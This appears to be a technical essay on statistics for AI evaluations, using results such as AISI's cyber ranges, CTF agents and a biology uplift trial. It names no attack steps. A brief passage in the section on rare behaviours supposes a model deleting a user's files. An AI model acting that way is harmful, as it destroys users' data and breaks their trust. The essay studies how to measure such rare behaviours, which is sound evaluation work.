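The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges for models to attack. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

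Three completions in 10 runs show that the model can finish the range. One would have been enough, because a model can't get through 32 linked steps by guessing. But 10 runs give only a rough estimate of how often it finishes, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60%.

For an existence claim, checking the successful runs is more useful than adding new ones. "Zero Energy" is a harder range with stronger defences and no planted route in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more GPT-6 Astra run cut short by an infrastructure problem. But a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI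 intended. The 23 successes show what the models can do with that extra access, and another hundred runs on the same network would not show whether they could succeed without it.

Failures are weaker evidence than successes. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts, but a model with a 26% chance of finishing each attempt would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

### Why hard tasks do not excuse small suites

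Developers often accept very small suites when the tasks are hard. Wang suggests a reason: nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem in mathematics. This argument works only when success is extremely unlikely, and then nearly every attempt fails and the evaluator learns nothing from it. Once models succeed some of the time, results on hard tasks vary by chance as they do on other tasks, so the usual standard errors apply.

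The Last Ones reached that point in April. Until then, a single completion was a notable result. Evaluators now want to know which model completes it more often, and ten attempts is a small sample for that question.

Wang also suggests getting more information from each task than a pass or a fail. AISI does this by counting the steps completed in each run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, with ten runs each. By a t test, that gap would be significant if the standard deviation between runs were below about 6.4 steps. Comparing only the runs that completed every step (3 of 10 against 0 of 10) gives p = 0.21.

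AISI's chart shows the range from the worst run to the best instead of a standard deviation, and that range grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs and 3.5 with 15. Three of the models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and 5 beyond that, so their bands would tend to narrow at that point even if the models became no more consistent.

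Having few hard tasks also limits AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) notes that the longer estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that a bigger sample might include long tasks that models find harder or easier. Mythos Preview passed all six every time, so repeating them would add almost no information.

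### Very large gaps on one task

*Fisher's exact test* compares two success rates without a normal approximation. It holds the total number of passes fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them between the two models at least as unevenly as observed.

Suppose the new model passes a task in all three of its trials and the old model fails all three. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs pass, and if the models were equally good, each would be equally likely. In two of the 20, one model gets all three passes, so p = 2/20, or 0.10. This pattern, where one model always passes and the other always fails, is called *complete separation*. With n trials per model, its p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n.

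The last two columns below give the chance of a significant result when the models' true success rates are far apart.

| Trials per model | p-value for complete separation | Power, 95% against 5% | Power, 90% against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 66% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 91% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | over 99% | 96% |

A comparison with three trials per model can never reach significance. With four trials each, it can do so only if one model passes every trial and the other fails every trial. Five is a much better minimum because it allows one exception to that pattern, as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 still gives p = 0.048.

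GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Even two failures in two attempts would give p = 0.011 against 12 successes in 12. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would still give p = 0.033, for 11 of 12 against 0 of 2. Small designs are attractive on such a range because runs are long and expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

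The test covers one setup per model, so the conclusion applies only to this network, harness and token budget. AISI warns that better scaffolding or a bigger budget could improve the results. Sol might then finish the range too.

### The same direction on every task

A claim about a kind of task requires several tasks, but each can have few trials if the same model wins on every task. A two-sided sign test needs at least six independent tasks to reach p < 0.05, because 6 wins out of 6 give p = 0.031 and 5 out of 5 give p = 0.063.

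This design is as fragile as the one with four trials per model. To have an 80% chance of winning all six tasks, the new model must have about a 96% chance of winning each one. Extra trials per task help, because they make luck less likely to reverse the result on a task where the new model is truly better. If the new model is only somewhat better on average, and worse on a few tasks, the evaluator needs the larger samples given by the sample-size formula.

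### Ten trials do not rank two good models

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The April version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished it in 3 of 10. Fisher's test gives p = 0.37 for either comparison, and Newcombe's interval for the 30-point gap runs from −12 to +60 points.

The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's second range, in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that a model can finish it. The April version had never done so. If that version also had ten attempts, this gap alone gives p = 0.21, and an exact test that combines the two ranges (keeping each range's runs separate) gives about 0.07. So the newer checkpoint is probably better, as AISI concluded, but the completion counts aren't enough to confirm it.

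If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, ten trials of each model would give a significant result only 12% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 49 trials of each.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

With ten trials per model, a gap must be at least 50 points to reach p < 0.05 on Fisher's exact test. A gap of exactly 50 points reaches it only if the models score 0 and 5, or 5 and 10. Scores of 2 and 7, for example, give p = 0.07.

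A result can therefore be significant only if the observed gap is very large, even when the true gap is small. Suppose the new model passes a task 60% of the time and the old one 50%. The test is significant in about 2% of experiments. When a significant result favours the new model, the observed lead averages 62 percentage points, about six times the true lead. About one significant result in 13 favours the old model.

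The exaggeration shrinks as the true gap grows, but slowly. For true rates of 60% and 30%, the average significant lead is 64 points, still more than double the true gap of 30. An evaluator who finds a 60-point lead in ten trials has good evidence that the new model is better on that task, but should expect a smaller lead in a repeat.

### No significant difference is not evidence of equality

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. Its evidence included GPT-5.5 finishing The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos. (AISI's later figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 of 10.) Fisher's test gives p = 1 for 3 against 2, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. But the interval for Mythos's lead runs from −26 to +44 percentage points, so the result is compatible with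 either model being far better. GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos on a range of other security tasks, and any case for similar ability has to be based on those results.

As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough evaluation can't detect anything, so failing to find a difference proves nothing by itself. To support a claim of equality, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*. The usual one is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests":

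1. Choose a margin, ε, the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Test whether the new model's true lead is above −ε, and separately whether it is below +ε, each at the 5% level.
3. Claim equivalence only if both tests are significant.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −ε and +ε. It reverses the burden of proof, so a small or noisy experiment fails to show equality instead of appearing to show it.

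The number of trials follows from the same reasoning as the sample-size formula. Suppose the two models are truly equal. Each one-sided test needs 1.645 standard errors, and an 80% chance of passing both needs another 1.28 (because the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side). The margin must therefore be 2.93 standard errors wide, which gives

n = 8.56 × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / ε²

For one cell per model in the running example, with variances of 0.15 and a 5-point margin, n is 8.56 × 0.30 / 0.0025, or about 1,030 trials of each model. If both models passed half the time, n would be about 1,710. At $168 a run, 1,030 trials would cost about $173,000 per model. This calculation also assumes the models are exactly equal. If one were truly 2 points better, showing that the gap is below 5 points would take about 2,060 trials of each.

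Spread over the 12 tasks of the running example, 1,030 trials in one condition is 86 per cell. That supports equivalence on those 12 tasks only. No number of trials on 12 tasks could establish equivalence for the wider population of tasks, because variation between tasks alone leaves a standard error of 4.1 points and the test needs one no larger than 1.7. The evaluator would need about 170 tasks with ten trials each, or about 70 tasks with unlimited trials.

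Equivalence is easier to show with paired results on many questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses an equivalence margin of 2 points on 1,037 questions from a law school admission test, but reports only significance tests for an official 77-question test. By the formula, 1,037 questions are enough if two sets of answers differ in correctness on no more than about 5% of them. With 77 questions, the two sets could not differ on even one.

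#### Choosing the margin

If the margin is wide enough, almost any two scores count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, found that 12 models did equally well in both languages within a margin of 10 points. For four of them, McNemar's test also showed a significant difference, of at most 4.8 points. These results are consistent because the difference is real but smaller than the tolerance that the benchmark allows in its difficulty levels. Someone choosing a model for Korean users might care about 4.8 points and find the 10-point margin too wide.

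*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale on the grounds that human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48, and repeated the test at 3 and 7. Reporting several margins is good practice, but a large gap between groups doesn't make a 5-point difference unimportant when choosing between the top models. The evaluator should base the margin on the decision the comparison will inform, and set it before seeing the results.

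Equivalence tests can also pass merely because the runs vary so little. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, found two conditions equivalent within 5 points, based on three runs each. The study acknowledges that the runs differed only through randomness on the server and were not independent samples. With so little variation the test is easy to pass, and it shows at most that the two totals are close on the same problems. The study kept the result for each of its 5,000 problems but didn't link the results across conditions. Linking them would have allowed a paired interval, which would support the claim much better.

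### Rare behaviours

One case of a model deleting a user's files proves that it can happen, but showing that it almost never happens takes many more trials. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in ten trials. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without the behaviour to conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%.

Comparing two models is even harder. If both have hundreds of runs and one never shows the behaviour, the other must show it at least six times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level on Fisher's test, because 5 against 0 gives p of about 0.06. If the old model shows the behaviour in 1% of runs and the new one never does, the evaluator needs about 800 runs of each for an 80% chance of seeing at least six cases. If the new model halves the rate from 2% to 1%, the evaluator needs at least 2,300 runs of each.

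Few teams can afford that for long agent tasks. It is cheaper to record a more common step that leads to the behaviour, such as requesting permission to delete files, or to build tasks that make the behaviour more likely. Both give more information per run, but a difference between models on such tasks doesn't directly show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### A study with unequal numbers of runs

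In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (May 2026), Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues tested agents on 30 web security puzzles in which the agent must break into a small website and find a hidden string. They built three agents. The simplest has one component, the Executor. The second adds an Evaluator that criticises each action, and the third also adds a Planner. They ran each of these three times per puzzle and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which they ran only once because of usage limits. Claude Code also cost more per puzzle than the GPT-5 agents ($1.26 against $0.59 to $0.90).

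| Agent | Runs per puzzle | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Executor | 3 | 9 of 30 | – | – |
| GPT-5, Executor | 3 | 19 of 30 | 12 | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| GPT-5, with Evaluator | 3 | 19 of 30 | 14 | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| GPT-5, with Planner and Evaluator | 3 | 19 of 30 | 16 | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 1 | 19 of 30 | – | 19 of 30 (63%) |

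The difference between **GPT-5 and GPT-4.1** is very likely statistically significant. Both used the same Executor design with three runs per puzzle, and GPT-5 solved 19 puzzles while GPT-4.1 solved nine. The paired p-value depends on how many puzzles only GPT-4.1 solved, but it stays below 0.05 unless there were at least six. It is hard to believe that there were that many, because GPT-5 would have had to fail every run on most of the nine puzzles GPT-4.1 solved.

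The results don't support the claim that **Claude Code performed about as well as the custom agents**, because the equal scores of 19 compare one Claude Code attempt with the best of three for the others. Two more runs could have raised Claude Code's count but not lowered it. Per run, Claude Code succeeded 63% of the time, against 50% to 59% for the others, a lead of 4 to 13 points. By Wang's shortcut, the standard error of a paired difference on 30 puzzles is about 9 points, so the data can't show that Claude Code is better, or that it is equal within any useful margin. Even a clear lead wouldn't show whether the model or the harness was responsible, since both differ.

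The comparison could have been fair without more runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also compared unequal numbers of runs, one at temperature 0 and three at the default temperature. But it averaged the three runs for each item, and an average doesn't tend to rise with the number of runs as a best score does.

The claim that **the Planner makes results more consistent** is plausible but unsettled. All three custom agents had the same number of runs, so the comparison is fair, and the figures improve at each step. But on 30 puzzles, the most complex agent had only eight more successful runs than the simplest. If both solved the same 19 puzzles, a paired test gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.13, depending on which puzzles each agent solved only some of the time. Narrowing that range would require results for each puzzle, not just the totals.

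The failed runs are better evidence for the shared ceiling at 19 than the matching scores are. None of the agents had a browser, and the three cross-site scripting puzzles require one to run the attack. Bouchari and colleagues found that the Planner recognised the weakness in all three, but the agent could not exploit it. Reading a few failed runs explains that result better than a hundred more runs would. It also implies that the ceiling is partly due to the tools and could rise if the agents had a browser.

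### How much evidence each claim needs

The trial counts below assume 80% power where a test is involved, and the variances of the running example for the two equivalence claims.

| Claim | Minimum design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model can complete a long, hard task | 1 verified success | Luck is an unlikely explanation, so checking the run matters more than repeating it |
| One model nearly always passes a task and another nearly always fails | 5 trials each | Complete separation gives p = 0.008, and one slip still gives 0.048 |
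| One model is better on nearly every task of a kind | 6 independent tasks, all in the same direction | 5 of 5 gives only p = 0.063 |
| One model passes a task 60% of the time and another 30% | About 49 trials each | Ten trials each would detect this gap only 12% of the time |
| Two models are within 5 points on one task | About 1,030 trials each | The whole 90% interval must fit inside the margin |
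| Two models are within 5 points on a kind of task | About 170 tasks, ten trials per cell | Extra trials can't remove variation between tasks |
| A behaviour occurs in under 1% of runs | About 300 runs with no cases | Fewer clean runs are compatible with a higher rate |
| One model shows a behaviour in 1% of runs and another never does | About 800 runs each | Significance takes at least six cases against none |
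| An agent with one run per task matches an agent with several | An equivalence test on per-run averages, task by task | The best of several runs rises with the number of runs |

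## Comparing many cells at once

A test that compares two equally good models has a 5% chance of a false positive. In the running example, an evaluator could compare the two generations separately on each of the 12 tasks under each of the two conditions, for a total of 24 comparisons. If the models were equally good in all of them, 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 comparisons would be significant on average. The comparisons are independent because different cells use different runs, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

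(With only ten pass-or-fail trials per cell, Fisher's exact test is stricter than its nominal 5%. If both models pass half the time, its actual false-positive rate is 1.3%, and the chance of at least one false positive in 24 tests is 27%.)

### Holm's method and the Benjamini-Hochberg method

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, m. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and finds at least as many real differences:

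1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the ones before it are significant.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* also sorts the p-values, but compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

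| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.026 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0417 | No |
| 0.400 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Without correction, five of these six results would be significant. Holm's method keeps two and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps 0.026, even though it misses its own threshold, because the larger p-value 0.030 meets its threshold.

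The methods differ because they control different errors. Holm's method limits the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of even one false positive, to 5%. If k of the m comparisons have no true difference, at most m − k real differences can come before the first of those k in the sorted list, so its threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of those k p-values falls below 0.05/k is at most 5%, however the comparisons are correlated.

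Benjamini-Hochberg limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of significant results that are false, to 5%. The guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively correlated. The method suits a search for tasks to investigate further, where one false lead among 20 does little harm. Holm's method is better when someone will act on each result.

Either correction makes small cells even less informative. Under Holm's method, the smallest of 24 p-values must be below 0.0021 to count as significant. With ten trials per model, Fisher's test gives a p-value that small only for a gap of at least 80 points, such as 9 of 10 against 1 of 10. Without correction, a gap of 50 points can be enough. A threshold of 0.0021 roughly doubles the number of trials each comparison needs, according to the sample-size formula.

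Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The analysis focused on the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking but corrected for all 36 pairs, because the ranking puts every pair in order. After correction, three of the eight gaps, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Their uncorrected p-values were roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so the whole ranking would have counted as significant without the correction. Chandrahas had only total scores and so could not run a paired test, which compares models question by question and might still separate these models.

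All three gaps had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, but that doesn't mean the evidence for them was equally strong. Software usually applies Holm's method by multiplying the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, then raising any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. In the table above, 0.026 × 4 is 0.104, while 0.030 × 3 and 0.045 × 2 are both 0.090, so all three results get an adjusted p-value of 0.104.

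### Naming one primary comparison in advance

An evaluator can avoid this penalty for the most important comparison by naming it as primary before the first run and testing it at the full 5% threshold. If the evaluator tests the other comparisons only when the primary result is significant, and uses Holm's method for them, the chance of any false positive stays at 5%.

The natural choice for the main comparison in the running example is the average difference over all 12 tasks and both conditions. For these tasks, its standard error is √(0.30/240), or 3.5 points, so the design can detect a true lead of about 10 points. The minimum detectable difference in a single cell is about 49 points without correction and 68 points at Holm's strictest threshold. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) follows a similar plan, with one pooled comparison as the main result and Holm's method for five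 model-specific comparisons.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 shows why the choice has to come first. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. One group of 77 could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, while the other 76 had only the internet. The preregistered primary outcome was completing three core tasks, which 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the other group did (p = 0.76).

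In cell culture, one of four tasks used as secondary outcomes, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). The gap was significant among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025). A researcher who was free to choose an outcome afterwards could have reported that as the main finding. Holm's method would multiply the smallest of the four p-values by four, giving 0.24 for all participants and 0.10 for the regular attenders, neither of which is significant.

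Looking at a single comparison repeatedly as results arrive also creates extra chances of a false positive, but it needs a different correction.

### Whether the gain depends on the condition

If the two conditions are with and without web search, the evaluator may want to know whether the new generation gained more with search than without. This is an *interaction*, a difference between two differences:

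(new − old, with search) − (new − old, without search)

If each of the four averages has variance v and their errors are independent, the interaction has variance 4v. The average generation effect is half the sum of the same two differences, so its variance is 4v/4, or v. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large, and detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many trials. For the 12 tasks in the running example, the standard errors are 3.5 points for the average generation effect and 7.1 for the interaction.

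Interactions are also often smaller than average effects. Gelman suggests half the size as a reasonable default in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Halving the effect quadruples the required sample again, which gives the 16 in the title. The table applies this to an average gain of 10 points, which about 470 runs can detect with 80% power on these 12 tasks.

| Gain with search | Gain without search | Interaction | Runs needed to detect the interaction |
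|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | 470 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 1,880 |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 7,540 |

In the last case, a study with 80% power for the average gain has only 10% power for the interaction. Gelman shows that statistically significant estimates of the interaction would then be more than three times too large on average. The interaction has four times the variance of the average gain, but only twice the variance of the gain under one condition, which is 2v.

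To generalize to the wider population of tasks, the evaluator can calculate the interaction (the difference of differences) for each task and use a t interval on the 12 values. If the new model's true lead on a task under one condition is unrelated to its lead under the other, the variance is still four times as large. If the lead is the same under both, differences between tasks cancel out of the interaction, and the factor falls to 1.7.

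Many researchers skip the interaction test and note that the gain was significant under one condition but not the other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the likely reasons so many small interaction studies appear to succeed. Suppose the new model gains 12 points with search (p = 0.02) and 8 without (p = 0.11). The interaction is only 4 points, with a standard error of 7.1 (p = 0.57).

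In Hong and colleagues' study, for example, nonverbal reasoning scores significantly predicted success at cell culture in the internet-only group (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.02) but not in the group with language models (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost the same, and a direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.90).

### Partial pooling, step by step

Corrections change the threshold for significance but not the estimate for each cell. *Partial pooling* uses the results from all the cells to improve each estimate. The mixed models that NIST recommends do this for question difficulty.

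Suppose a pilot runs the new model five times on each of 12 tasks. It passes 70% of all the runs, but only 2 of 5 on one task. That task may be harder, or the model may have been unlucky. A *beta-binomial model* weighs the two explanations:

1. Assume that each task's true success rate comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means that the tasks are more alike.
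2. Estimate a and b from the results. Suppose the observed success rates have a variance of 0.057 across tasks. Trial noise should account for about 0.038 of this, which leaves 0.019 for real differences. A Beta distribution with mean m and variance v has a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1. Here that is about 10, so the distribution is Beta(7, 3).
3. Add the task's own two passes and three failures, which gives Beta(9, 6).
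4. The mean of that distribution, 60%, is the estimate. The middle 95% runs from 35% to 82%.

The estimate is a weighted average of the task's own rate, 40%, and the overall rate, 70%. The task's own rate has a weight of n/(n + a + b), where n is its number of trials. Here that weight is one third, and the overall rate gets the other two thirds. With more trials, the estimate moves closer to the task's own rate, so a result of 40 in 100 would give an estimate of 43%.

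The interval narrows because the other tasks add as much information as ten extra trials. Without the other tasks, a uniform prior would give an interval from 12% to 78%. If the assumptions are right, partial pooling reduces the typical error for a task from about 20 points to 11. A full *hierarchical model* also gives a and b their own priors, so the interval reflects the uncertainty in estimating them from only 12 tasks.

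The pull makes estimates worse when one cell really is different. Suppose the new model can't read a file format that only one task uses, and its true success rate on that task is 20%. If it passes 2 of 10 trials, the same Beta(7, 3) prior gives an estimate of 45% and an interval of 24% to 67%, which excludes the true rate. Using only that task's results would give an interval of 6% to 52%, which includes it. An outlier like this raises the estimated spread between tasks, which weakens the pull, but one task in 12 may not raise it enough.

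This is a serious drawback for an evaluator looking for tasks on which the new generation has got worse, because pooling hides those results. It helps to pool only tasks that the evaluator has no reason to expect to differ, to show the raw counts beside the pooled estimates, and to run more trials in any cell that looks odd.

### When the prior decides the result

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example in which a bootstrap and a hierarchical model disagree. Model A has a true accuracy of 50% on each of three tasks. Model B has 52.5% on the first task and 50% on the other two, so B's true average lead is 0.8 points.

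| | Task 1 (200 questions) | Task 2 (10,000) | Task 3 (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Model B, correct | 115 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The average gives each task equal weight, so the 200-question task contributes most of the noise. The bootstrap interval for B's lead runs from −1.0 to +5.9 points, while the hierarchical model's interval runs from +0.3 to +2.1. Longjohn and colleagues conclude that the bootstrap gives the wrong answer and the hierarchical model the right one.

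The example is weak evidence for hierarchical models, because the prior already favours B. The prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task for each model, and is centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. If the models had identical results on all three tasks, this prior would still give B a lead of 0.3 to 2.0 points. If both models had the prior centred on 50%, the actual results would give an interval of about −0.7 to +1.0 points, which includes zero. The bootstrap interval contains the true lead, so the bootstrap wasn't really wrong.

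A comparison of two generations should therefore use the same prior for both, unless the evaluator has earlier data that justify different priors and reports how much the prior affects the result.

### Pooling the tasks in the biology trial

Hong and colleagues used partial pooling because few participants finished the harder tasks. Their hierarchical model combined all five tasks in the trial and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models would make success on a similar new task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

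The observed ratio for completing the three core tasks was 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the pooled ratio was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Pooling narrowed the interval. It also moved the estimate from below 1 to above 1, because the group with language models did better on four of the five tasks.

The result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a moderate disadvantage. The researchers added this analysis after the planned one. Five tasks give little information about how much the benefit varies across tasks, and the tasks may differ in ways that make pooling misleading. The language models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced incorrect DNA sequences for molecular cloning. Because the trial used mid-2025 models, it provides little evidence about how much current models would help.

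### HiBayES and the claim that pooling needs no correction

The UK AI Security Institute has built free software for fitting hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on GAIA, with four models, 165 tasks and ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a model passed all ten repeats or failed all ten. A beta-binomial model predicted these results better than an ordinary binomial one, and the paper recommends the beta-binomial for agent evaluations.

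Partial pooling in a hierarchical model pulls extreme cells towards the average, so fewer of them look different by chance. Luettgau and colleagues also state that hierarchical models need no correction for multiple comparisons, because they estimate everything at once. But the protection comes from the pooling rather than from estimating everything at once, and it depends on the assumptions about how cells vary. Unlike Holm's method, it doesn't guarantee a 5% family-wise error rate. An evaluator who needs that guarantee can simulate results with no true differences, fit the hierarchical model to them, and count how often it shows a difference.

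The paper's rule for reading intervals is less sound. Under this rule, two models count as different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose one model passes 5 of 10 trials and another passes 650 of 1,000. With uniform priors, their intervals are about 23–77% and 62–68%, so they would count as equivalent, although the true gap could be 40 points. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance avoids this problem. Requiring no overlap is also too strict a test for a difference, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Longjohn and colleagues use 83.4% intervals in their charts for this reason, and recommend an interval for the difference itself.

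HiBayES also reports that extra reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones, because only the interval for hard tasks included zero. This is the same mistake as inferring that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. Supporting the claim requires an interval for the difference between the effect on hard tasks and the effects on easy and medium ones.

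*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later study with the same software, found that the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. This stability is useful for small suites, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

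### More than two models

The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of models, from 6 pairs with four models to 15 with six. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, August 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected paired tests found at least one false difference in 19% of simulations, and Bonferroni's correction reduced this to 4%. The uncorrected rate would have been 26% if the six tests were independent, but tests that share a model are correlated.

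The paper recommends starting with a *repeated-measures analysis of variance*, which tests all the models together. It treats each score as

overall average + effect of the model + effect of the question + noise

The question effect accounts for differences in question difficulty that all the models share, as pairing does for two models. The test statistic, F, is the variation between the models' averages divided by the variation that remains after accounting for models and questions. A large F is evidence that at least one model differs from the others.

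With two models, this is exactly the paired t test. Let d̄ be the average difference over n questions and s the standard deviation of the differences. The variation between models is then nd̄²/2 and the remaining variation is s²/2, so F = nd̄²/s², which is the square of d̄/(s/√n), the paired t statistic. In one condition of the running example, a 12-point lead with a standard error of 6.5 points gives t = 1.86 and F = 3.46, and both have a p-value of 0.09. (The evaluator averages the ten trials in each cell first, so n is 12.)

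Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%, and the joint test was significant (p = 0.0005). An analysis that ignored which question each score came from gave p = 0.013, because differences in question difficulty added noise. Five of the 15 pairs were significant without correction and three with Holm's method. One of those three missed significance in a mixed model, with p = 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Even a corrected ranking can therefore depend on which reasonable analysis is used.

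A significant F doesn't identify which models differ, and follow-up tests on pairs of models still need Holm's method or a similar correction. If one of six models is much worse than the rest, F will nearly always be significant, but uncorrected tests of the ten pairs among the other five can still produce false positives. The F test also assumes that every pair's differences are about equally variable, which is doubtful when only some of the models are closely related. Separate paired tests with Holm's method don't need that assumption.

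With many models, Holm's method can be stricter than necessary because the comparisons overlap. In an example from Arawjo, testing eight models with five prompts each gives 40 combinations and 780 pairs. Arawjo's simulations of small suites support two refinements. Shaffer's method relaxes the thresholds by using logical links between comparisons, such as the fact that if A and B differ, a third model can't be equal to both. The Romano-Wolf method resamples the data to measure how strongly the tests are correlated, but Arawjo recommends it only for suites of at least 30 items.

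Making fewer comparisons often helps more than using a better correction. If the aim is to find out which of five new models beat the current one, only five of the 15 pairs need testing, and Holm's strictest threshold rises from 0.0033 to 0.01.

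## Stopping early without inflating false positives

An evaluator who tests the same comparison again after every batch of runs also needs a correction, even though the question stays the same.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example adds two trials per cell at a time in one condition, tests the difference after each batch, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. That allows up to five looks at the data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall false-positive rate for equally spaced looks, and the stricter threshold that would bring it back to 5%:

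| Looks | False-positive rate, stopping at p < 0.05 | Threshold at each look for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Five independent tests would give a false positive rate of 23%. The rate is lower here because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and an evaluator who keeps looking indefinitely will eventually find a significant difference between two identical models.

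If runs end because the budget ran out, an ordinary test is still valid, though less powerful than planned. This holds only if the scores had no influence on when the runs ended. An evaluator who doubles the number of runs whenever the first result misses significance is testing twice, and has an 8% false-positive rate. A budget in dollars can also depend on the scores, because failed runs often continue until they hit a limit, which makes them cost more. It is safer to set the budget as a number of runs.

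### Planning the looks in advance

A *group-sequential design* fixes the number of looks and the threshold for each one before the first run. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. The O'Brien-Fleming version is very strict at first and ends close to 0.05. For conclusions about the 12 tasks in the running example, these are the leads that would stop the evaluation at each look:

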